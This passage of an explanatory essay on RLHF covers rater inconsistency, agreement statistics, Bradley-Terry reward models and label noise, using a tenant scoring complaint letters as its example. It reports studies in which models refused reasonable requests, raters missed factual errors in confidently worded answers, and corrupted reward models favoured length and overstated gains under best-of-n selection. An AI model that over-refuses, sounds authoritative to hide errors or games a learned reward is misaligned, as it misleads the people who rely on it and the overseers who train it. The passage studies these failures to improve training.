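They next asked whether the same instances were difficult in both formats. They called an instance ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of choices. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Chance alone would give roughly 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how one matches single replies to pairs. The correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was 0.2. So a few instances seem to be hard in both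 formats.

With only two students per instance, one careless answer can make an easy case look ambiguous, which lowers the measured overlap. *Artificial Hivemind* has better data for this question, with 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs. Even when Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled all four judgements of each ambiguous instance across both formats, agreement rose only to about the level of chance.

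In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that experts agreed more when choosing between paintings than when rating them. The 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.795 with choices and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. Choosing took far more work, with 612 choices for every 50 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the choices' advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. That advantage could come from the experts' training, from the named criteria (Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined), or from the five-point scale, which gives many of 50 paintings the same rating.

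Choices are usually preferred partly because they cancel the difference between strict and generous raters. With a single teacher that difference doesn't arise, and the tenant only has to keep her own scoring consistent. She also needs a common scale to judge whether round four is better than round one, because choices within a round don't compare one round with another. Zhao and colleagues used choices to set the order and ratings that experts agreed on to set the scale. A teacher could do something similar by keeping a few old letters with settled scores and looking at them before each session.

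### The errors that raters missed

Hosking and colleagues (ICLR 2024) studied what a single overall score leaves out. They had models from 2023 summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked the responses for ten types of error, and another rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Using regression, the researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating by about 0.95 points, a factual error by 0.35, and misrepresenting something in the request by 0.21. Training a policy on such scores would therefore penalise refusing reasonable requests much more than making factual errors.

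In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. The researchers checked some of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of responses with an error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresented request: workers | Misrepresented request: researchers |
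|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Workers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, although the researchers found the most there. Overall ratings were also highest for authoritative responses, at 3.84, compared with 3.75 for responses with no instruction and 2.95 for cautious ones. Some of the drop for cautious responses must come from refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models were told to be cautious.

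The evidence that workers miss most factual errors is stronger than the evidence on tone. The researchers checked 300 responses, about 60 for each style of instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is around two responses. They also knew what they were testing. The workers' rates are based on about 300 responses per style, so the fall from 4.3% to 2.2% is about six responses. The difference between cautious and authoritative responses is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which left less to check.

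The workers had instructions to look facts up, but probably little time to do it. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair, with seven types of error to look for in each response. The tenant noticed the invented deadline in her second draft because she needed that letter and looked up the law. She might not look it up if she were scoring her 300th letter in a session.

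Nobody appears to have repeated the test of assertive wording with recent models, but related work supports its result. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators had a weak tendency to save effort by reporting too few of the errors in an AI system's suggestions. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels showing whether a person or an AI had written a comment biased people's judgements of its logic more than they biased language models' judgements. Formatting seems to matter less to people. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, with a margin of 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five model judges preferred the formatted version far more often.

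A teacher who cares about facts should score factual accuracy separately, and check the facts before she reads for tone. Otherwise a confident letter with an invented deadline could easily get an 8.

### Learning from comments as well as numbers

Li and colleagues combined numerical rewards with comments in 2016. In their simulator, a scripted teacher asked about a short story or a film, the bot picked an answer, and the teacher replied with a sentence such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton." In the main task the bot received a reward for only half of its correct answers, so a zero could follow either a wrong answer or a correct one.

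Besides imitation of rewarded answers and forward prediction, which learns by predicting the teacher's comments, they tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method that changes the weights in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability the bot gave to its answer, r the reward and b the baseline. Imitation and REINFORCE worked about equally well, as long as the imitating bot sometimes tried random answers. Without them it could get stuck on a few answers and never discover that others would be rewarded. A policy that writes four near-identical letters has the same problem.

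Li and colleagues stopped forward prediction from fluctuating between rounds by giving each kind of comment equal weight in training. Accuracy then stayed at 97% or above in all six rounds.

In the experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 37.5% with rewards alone, 35.8% with comments alone, and 44.1% with both. When Li and colleagues withheld all the new rewards and kept the comments, the combined method still reached 43.1%, so the rewards for 10,000 answers added only one percentage point.

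Accuracy depended heavily on the content of the comments. In a comparison with scripted comments, a bot answered 18.8% of questions correctly when it was told only whether its answers were right or wrong, and 36.1% when the comments on wrong answers included the right answer.

The workers could supply this information because they could see the correct answer as they wrote. A tenant who writes "too stiff" about a letter identifies a fault without supplying a better letter. Having the correct answer also made the workers' feedback far more consistent than a teacher's opinion of a letter would be. The bot gave only one short answer per question, so nobody had to compare several good responses.

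CH-Wang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its own responses, correcting one disliked passage at a time, and then trained it on pairs of earlier and later versions. Four people compared the trained models' responses, and their comparisons were used to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The model trained on rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, and part of the gap may come from the extra training on finished rewrites that only the first model received. One common training method also failed on these nearly identical pairs, so rewrites may need a different update from ordinary choices.

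## How consistent human raters are

The tenant scored her four letters 8, 5, 5 and 2. If she scores them again next week without looking at the old scores, she might give them 7, 6, 4 and 3. Self-consistency is how closely one person's scores for the same letters match on different occasions. Agreement between raters is how closely different people's scores for the same letters match, such as the tenant's and her brother's.

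A rater's consistency with their own earlier scores can differ a lot from their agreement with other raters. One rater may like blunt letters and another friendly ones, in which case each could repeat their own scores perfectly while they disagreed about every letter. Two raters who both score erratically, however, will seldom agree with each other.

A loop with one teacher can measure only how consistent she is with herself, and only if she scores some responses twice. Having her brother score the same responses would show whether he shares her taste, but her scores could be perfectly consistent even if nobody else shared it.

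Most published figures measure agreement between raters. Researchers rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did.

### Measuring consistency

Two answers can match by luck, and luck produces more matches when there are few options or when one option is very common. Cohen's kappa, which Dsouza and Kovatchev used in a weighted form, corrects for this:

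κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each option came up. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which one of two labels makes up 95% of the answers. Chance alone would then produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% matches, so two raters who match 90% of the time do slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but suits numerical scores better, because it can count a 30-point difference as worse than a 3-point one. It also allows for missing ratings.

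Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was exactly 0. With only one rejection between them, the annotators provided almost no evidence of whether they would reject the same pairs. If the tenant accepts nearly every letter, she should look at the percentage agreement as well as kappa.

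For scores out of 100, a more useful measure is reliability, the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between responses:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

A letter's "true" score is the average the tenant would give it if she scored it many times without remembering her earlier scores. Suppose the true scores of her letters have a standard deviation of 10 points, and her error on each score has a standard deviation of 17. Reliability is 100 / (100 + 289) = 0.26, so about a quarter of the variance in her scores comes from differences between the letters and the rest is error.

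Averaging several scores for each letter helps if their errors are independent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k scores, where R is the reliability of one:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging four scores per letter raises reliability from 0.26 for a single score to 0.58, and reaching 0.80 takes twelve. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated responses from language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. From that correlation, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, which matches the reported figure.

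Reliability also depends on how much the letters' true scores vary. If their standard deviation were 20 points instead of 10, a single score would have a reliability of 0.58, the same as the average of four scores when the standard deviation is 10. If the policy drifted towards mode collapse and the standard deviation fell to 5, reliability would drop to 0.08, even if the tenant scored just as carefully.

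Highly reliable scores can still be wrong, because a consistent habit, such as the tenant's bonus for extra paragraphs, counts as part of a letter's "true" score.

### Judging the same thing twice

The repeat test most similar to a teacher's work is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one reply in each pair used personal information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs, or 68%.

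Suppose a person has a settled preference for every pair of replies but picks the preferred one only 80% of the time. Two choices on the same pair will then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This calculation ignores the option to call the replies about the same, but it suggests that about one choice in five went against the person's usual preference.

Strong preferences held up in 74% of pairs and slight ones in 59%. With only 75 pairs, that gap could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from the data for their reward model.

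Abercrombie and colleagues left a longer gap. They asked crowdworkers to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and to do it again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. These are the percentages of labels that matched:

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4 | 68.3 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2 | 63.6 |
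| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6 | 58.6 |
| Does an expression refer to anything? | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| All tasks | 74.2 | 66.7 |

Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. The texts were harder than usual, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose ones that earlier annotators had disagreed about. But each task had only two or three possible labels, so chance accounts for many of the matches. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reported almost the same figure, 74.5%, from an earlier experiment on hate speech.

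A second label from the same person differed from the first 26% of the time, and a label from someone else differed 33% of the time. Much of what looks like disagreement between people may therefore be inconsistency within each of them. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concludes that much of the variation lies between people. Its annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83% of answers. The two findings are compatible, because someone can be sure of an answer and be just as sure of a different one two weeks later.

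People may be more consistent when they describe something than when they say how much they like it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity. These rates are high for a five-point scale, but the sample is very small.

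Experts who know their criteria well can also be inconsistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels the reader had devised, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The reader read each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

The reader placed the boundaries fairly consistently (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but was much less consistent with the labels (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the labels often came in much the same order but started one step earlier or later. A teacher who behaves the same way may notice the same stiff sentence in a letter each time but change her mind about whether it is stiff enough to deduct points. However, this evidence comes from only one reader and a difficult kind of text.

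### One greeting, three scores

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue against taking scores at face value. They used two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were.

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to test whether a person would give the same item the same score twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They found these pairs using embeddings, lists of numbers that let a program measure how similar texts are, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

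Both rates probably overstate how inconsistent raters are. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same reply. In the other 71, the replies differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

In PluriHarms, all the pairs of scores came from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one such pair, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Under the definitions in their appendix, a rater who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher was consistent. This happened 106 times, but the 35.7% figure counts all 106 as inconsistent. For the three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than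 30. Even these pairs are open to argument, since one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

The appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM, about 55%, from a pool of 43,933 pairs. The rate is almost the same whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which suggests that many of the differences come from the replies. The reported average difference of 23.7 points seems to come from this larger pool too. If 80% of the 683 pairs were less than 15 points apart, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to give that figure.

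With an error of 17 points, as in the reliability example, two scores for the same letter would differ by at least 15 points 53% of the time, close to the rate in the larger pool. A rate of 19.9% would correspond to an error of about 8 points, if errors are normally distributed. With a true standard deviation of 10 points, reliability would be 0.26 for the larger error and 0.59 for the smaller. A human teacher's reliability could plausibly be anywhere in that range, and she would have to be tested to find out where.

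The most striking cases are exact repeats, where the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 with scores at least 15 points apart. The differences averaged 35 points and went as high as 90. They sorted the cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
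| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

This sample contains only inconsistent repeats, so it doesn't show how often people gave the same reply the same score. The causes are also guesses based mainly on the content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into the first group, on the assumption that nobody could have a real preference about them. But someone might give the same greeting 100 because it is faultless, 50 because it is ordinary and 10 because it contains nothing useful. That person would have a real opinion each time but would be judging the greeting by a different standard. Ghafouri and colleagues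 acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

The teacher may well score the tenant's letters more consistently than greetings, because the letters give her more to judge and she cares how they turn out.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall result. They split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

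The appendix gives counts instead. Using only the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones changed 11. If there were about 150 prompts, the 18.6% would be the two counts combined, and removing the less consistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts.

A bigger problem is how the study identified inconsistent raters. It sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of that rater's scores, without requiring any prompt to be scored twice. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones can therefore look inconsistent, while one who gives every privacy question a 70 will look very consistent. This makes the 13-point difference weak evidence that unreliable raters are too lenient. It may instead show that people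 who make finer distinctions give lower harm scores on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. With only one teacher, removing her is not an option, so the practical question is why her scores changed.

### Why the same person changes a score

Suppose the tenant gives a letter 80 and, two weeks later, gives the same letter 55. The difference may be random error. If she has no exact sense of what 80 means, her scores will vary around a stable opinion, and more scores would give a better estimate of it.

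She may also have been careless the first time and missed an invented deadline. In that case the right score is 55, not the average of the two. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain most of the inconsistency they found, because it also appeared among people who passed attention checks, and it varied with wording and content. But passing an attention check shows only that someone was paying attention to that question.

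Another explanation is that the tenant had no settled opinion and formed one as she read. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have found many examples of this since the 1970s. In one, people choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. This could partly explain why the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study so often contradicted their own ratings when they chose between replies. The tenant may score a firm letter higher after a cold shower than she would in a warm office, and she would mean both scores, but neither would predict what she will want next month.

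The teacher's idea of a good letter may also change. She might first judge how likely a letter is to get the boiler fixed, and later how pleasant it is to read. A written definition of a good letter and separate scores for tone and effectiveness should reduce this change. The same difference between two people is hard to detect, because each can apply their own definition consistently.

Different people can also reasonably hold different opinions. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should keep such differences in their data rather than treat them as errors. Even when one teacher gives all the scores, they can vary because she has genuinely changed her mind.

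Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that measuring both kinds of consistency would separate some of these causes. They reasoned that a question is probably a matter of opinion if people disagree with each other but each stays consistent, and probably ambiguous or hard if they also disagree with themselves. Two specialists sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their labels did not match this pattern. The specialists also agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), so it is unclear whether the theory or the test was wrong. The simplest way to find out why a teacher changed a score may be to show her both scores and ask.

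### Does the noise average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some rating errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out when training combines thousands of scores. Many developers would say that rating errors matter little, because errors in opposite directions do cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues' data contain an example of each kind of error.

One pair of prompts asked, in different words, how a security researcher would take an app apart to find its weaknesses. For 22% of raters, the two scores were more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49 because individual raters' differences almost completely cancelled out.

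The other pair asked how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. 24% of raters gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart, and one gave 100 and 0. The averages across about 90 people were 80 and 65. Either the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction or the two requests were less equivalent than they looked. In either case, more ratings of the same kind would not remove the gap.

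With a single teacher, the errors must cancel out across her own letters instead of across people. Developers can also model the errors statistically, but they have to make assumptions about what caused them.

### Model judges also change their minds

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three language models judge the same material three times with identical instructions. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. The judges' verdicts were more repeatable when they decided whether a summary was consistent with an article, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 respectively.

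These models are small by late-2026 standards. Stronger judges may be more consistent, as the grader in Ye and Benton's story experiment seems to have been.

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it look perfectly consistent, but it repeats the same mistakes every time and its judgement doesn't improve. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling, Qwen's accuracy on the summaries was 79.2%. With sampling on, a single run averaged 79.4%, and a majority vote over three runs reached 80.6%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

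These figures can't show whether people or models are more consistent, because the models repeated the task immediately, while people in the repeat tests came back days or weeks later. People may also remember their earlier answers, whereas each run of a model starts fresh. This makes averaging easier with models. Three runs give three separate attempts, but if the tenant scores a letter three times in an afternoon, she may just repeat her first score.

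### Agreement, and whose judgement counts

Developers have long used agreement between people to check preference data. In its early work on summarising Reddit posts, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, defined a good summary and monitored how often the contractors agreed with its researchers. In an earlier project, workers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the models trained on those ratings reflected this.

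Even experts often agree only moderately. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports, and three experts judged each one. Pairs of experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was highest on law and regulation (0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35). In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier also used, kappa was 0.49 for crowdworkers and 0.41 for experts, though the experts reached 0.71 in a second round.

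The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its data, which is probably too low. If each expert independently sides with a common opinion 83% of the time, two experts will agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always gave the common opinion would match a single expert 83% of the time. Two noisy judgements agree with each other less often than either agrees with the underlying opinion, whether they come from two experts or from one teacher scoring the same reply twice.

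Whether low agreement is a problem depends on what the scores are for. Coyne (2026) describes three roles that annotators can have in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which gives the designers a reason to follow the annotators' decision even if they disagree with it, much as people follow a legislature's decisions.

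The right check on annotators depends on their role. If they extend the designers' judgement, developers can compare their answers with the designers' own. If they provide evidence about facts, they should tend to agree with each other, because the facts are the same for everyone. If they represent the public, their disagreement may be what the developer needs to know about. Coyne also argues that a lone annotator can't have authority just by being an annotator. Authority requires a random or representative group, and the designers have to accept its decisions.

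A single teacher's scores are therefore most trustworthy when she trains a model for her own use. The tenant's own taste in letters is then the standard, and her scores need only express it reliably. If a company sells the model to other tenants, it is using her scores to estimate theirs, and her self-consistency can't show whether that estimate is good.

Coyne recommends splitting judgements into separate qualities and giving raters the role that suits each one. For the boiler letters, the tenant can decide on tone by herself. Whether a legal deadline exists is a question of fact, so a housing lawyer's opinion should count for more than hers, and two lawyers who disagree have a reason to look it up. If the company has to decide whether its model may write threatening letters, neither the tenant nor the lawyer has the authority to decide for everyone. A single score out of ten combines all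 of these judgements, so nobody can tell afterwards which standard it should have met.

### Fatigue and drift

A teacher's scoring may also change over time, getting worse during a long session or gradually stricter or more lenient over weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues review experiments which suggest that raters' self-consistency depends on the time between ratings. In 2010, a team led by another researcher called Li had people repeat a task of matching words in translated sentences after one week, two weeks or a month, and self-consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same for ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days.

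Memory could explain part of the decline. After a few minutes, people may remember their answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Their standards could also have shifted. The percentage of matching answers can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the changes went in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible source of error but did not measure it.

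A teacher can separate drift from random error in her numerical scores by scoring the same responses twice. The average change shows whether she has become stricter or more lenient. The standard deviation of the changes, divided by √2, estimates the random error in a single score. To test for fatigue, she could score some responses at the start of a session and others at the end, then score both groups again on another day when she is fresh. If fatigue makes her scores less reliable, the late scores should change more.

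Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If the tenant has 400 letters to score, 5% is 20 letters, which is enough to detect large problems but not small ones. With an error of 17 points, the average change over 20 letters has a standard error of 5.4 points, so it would be hard to tell if she became 5 points stricter. With an error of 5 points, the standard error is 1.6, and the same change would be clear.

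Drift does the most harm when the baseline can't remove it. If she becomes stricter only about legal language, the ranking of the letters changes, and the average over all 20 repeats may hide this. The repeated letters should therefore include several with legal claims and several without, so that she can check each group separately. Twenty letters are too few to do this precisely, but if she scores the same 20 again every few weeks, a slow change will become easier to see as the scores build up. Such a change could come from reading the model's writing during those weeks as well as from the passage of time.

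## Learning a reward from unreliable scores

The tenant might score 400 letters in a round, but the update may need rewards for tens of thousands. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where agents needed far more practice at simulated robotics tasks and Atari games than anyone could watch. With a learned reward, contractors had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of short clips per task and took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average.

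A learned reward can also be more reliable than the scores it is trained on. If the tenant scores 50 friendly letters and 50 stiff ones, the error on each score may be large, but the model estimates the value of friendliness from all 100. The model also learns her habits from the pooled scores, such as adding half a point for each extra paragraph.

### Fitting numbers and choices

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. According to Lambert, they often add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, the reward r for a prompt and response. Training then adjusts the weights until r fits the teacher's judgements.

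If the teacher gave numerical scores, the simplest method is regression, which minimizes the average of (r − s)², where r is the predicted reward and s is her score. The best prediction is the average score she would give to letters of that kind. Errors that average to zero don't change this average, though they make it harder to estimate. A model that reproduces every score exactly has therefore learned her errors too. Suppose the letters she scores average 60 out of 100 and one gets 80. With a reliability of 0.26, the best guess at its true score is 60 + 0.26 × 20, or about 65.

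Regression is also affected by changes in how the teacher uses the scale. If she is stricter on Fridays and scores most of the letters to the phone company then, the model will learn to score those letters lower. Subtracting the average score for each prompt removes this error, but it also removes the information that all four letters for a prompt were poor.

For choices and rankings, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p, and response i beats response j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

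P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.20 gives the better one a 90% chance.

The likelihood of a set of choices is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to them. Training maximises this product, which is the same as minimising the loss

L = −average of ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is the response the teacher chose and l the one she rejected. If the model puts one letter 2.20 ahead, the loss is 0.11 when the tenant chose that letter and 2.30 when she chose the other. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare.

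Each choice raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). This is 0.05 if the model scores the winner 3 higher, 0.5 if it scores the two equally, and 0.95 if it scores the winner 3 lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) claims that pairs with similar rewards have the most influence, but this is true only when the model and the teacher agree on the winner. A mistaken click on an easy pair has more influence than a careful choice between two close ones. Christiano and colleagues reduced the influence of such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.95 to 0.44.

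### An arbitrary zero

Regression keeps the tenant's own scale, but a reward fitted to choices has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such a reward as an absolute measurement. Adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the predicted choices either, because the tenant only compares letters that answer the same prompt. So if a letter to the landlord has a reward of 3.1 and one to the phone company has 1.4, we can't tell from her choices which is better.

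The reward's zero point can shift each time a developer refits the model, so the average reward might rise from 1 to 4 between rounds even though the letters are no better.

The scale should be more stable, since a gap of 2.20 always means a 90% preference, but it still depends on how consistently the teacher chooses and how long training lasts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that doubling the noise in a person's choices has the same effect as halving every gap, which turns a 90% preference into a 75% one. If the teacher judges each pair once and the reward model is large enough to match all her rankings, doubling every reward always lowers the loss slightly, so the scale depends on when the developer stops training.

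Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the choices, and rescaled each model's rewards separately before averaging them so that no model would dominate just because its numbers were larger. Rescaling also hides progress, since the average reward stays at zero even if every output improves.

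To compare rounds, the tenant could keep 50 old letters as a reference set. After each refit, the developer would shift and scale the new rewards so that the reference letters' rewards have the same average and spread as before. These letters should answer the prompts she wants to track, because the offset can differ between prompts. Rescaling can't fix a change in how the new model ranks the letters, but that change is a useful measure of reward stability.

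The fitted reward can rank responses differently even when the teacher's preferences stay the same. Suppose the tenant picks letter A over B 80% of the time for its tone, B over C 80% of the time for its length, and C over A 80% of the time for its facts. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the policy writes mostly A and B, the best fit ranks them A, C, B. If it writes mostly B and C, the best fit is B, A, C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when the Bradley-Terry model can't match the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which policy wrote the responses.

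### What random mistakes do

Suppose the tenant would pick the better of two letters 90% of the time, but then records the wrong answer in 20% of cases, whichever letter she meant. The better letter now wins in

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

of her recorded choices. The reward gap that matches 0.90 is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and the gap that matches 0.74 is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

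| True preference | Recorded preference | Reward gap without flips | Reward gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better letter still comes out ahead in every row, so with enough choices the model would rank the letters correctly. However, the large gaps shrink most, and none can exceed 1.39, because the recorded preference never rises above 80%. An insulting letter therefore loses less reward than it should, relative to one that is slightly stiff. The tenant would also need more choices to establish a preference equally well, about 2.8 times as many for close pairs.

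In most experiments, random errors do limited damage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the usual scaling trend held even when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noiseless ones, although the fit was slightly looser. But a teacher who spent 30 seconds on each choice would need 2,500 hours to produce 300,000 labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known winners. Accuracy was 80.4% with random noise in a quarter of the training labels, 75.7% with noise in half, and 53.2% when all the labels were random. On the hard chat questions, which are closer to choosing between four decent letters, accuracy fell from 67.8% with 25% noise to 54.8% with 75% noise.

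Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data before training reward models on them. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected replies halved with 16% of labels swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% swapped for one with 2 billion. Accuracy barely changed and was only 0.9 points lower with 10% of labels swapped.

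Wu treats this as corruption that the usual accuracy test fails to detect, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts much the same pattern. Random flips at a rate f multiply small gaps by 1 − 2f, or one half at f = 25%, without changing the order of the rewards. A smaller gap therefore does little harm by itself, particularly if the developer rescales the rewards.

More worryingly, the correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with 50% of the labels swapped, when the labels contained no information. A reward model may rely more on length when its labels give it little to learn from.

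Wu also used each reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from up to 64, and graded the selected replies with the model trained on clean labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, the selected replies were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's score for its selection still rose with the number of replies, because the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than a single score. A developer who watched only the learned reward would think the replies were improving.

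When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward signal almost disappeared. Swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact, which is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger update during training. A teacher's mistakes also tend to fall on close pairs, but they should do less harm than Wu's swaps. Wu reversed every label in that group, while a tenant who can't tell two letters apart will still get about half of such pairs right.

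### Mistakes that follow a pattern

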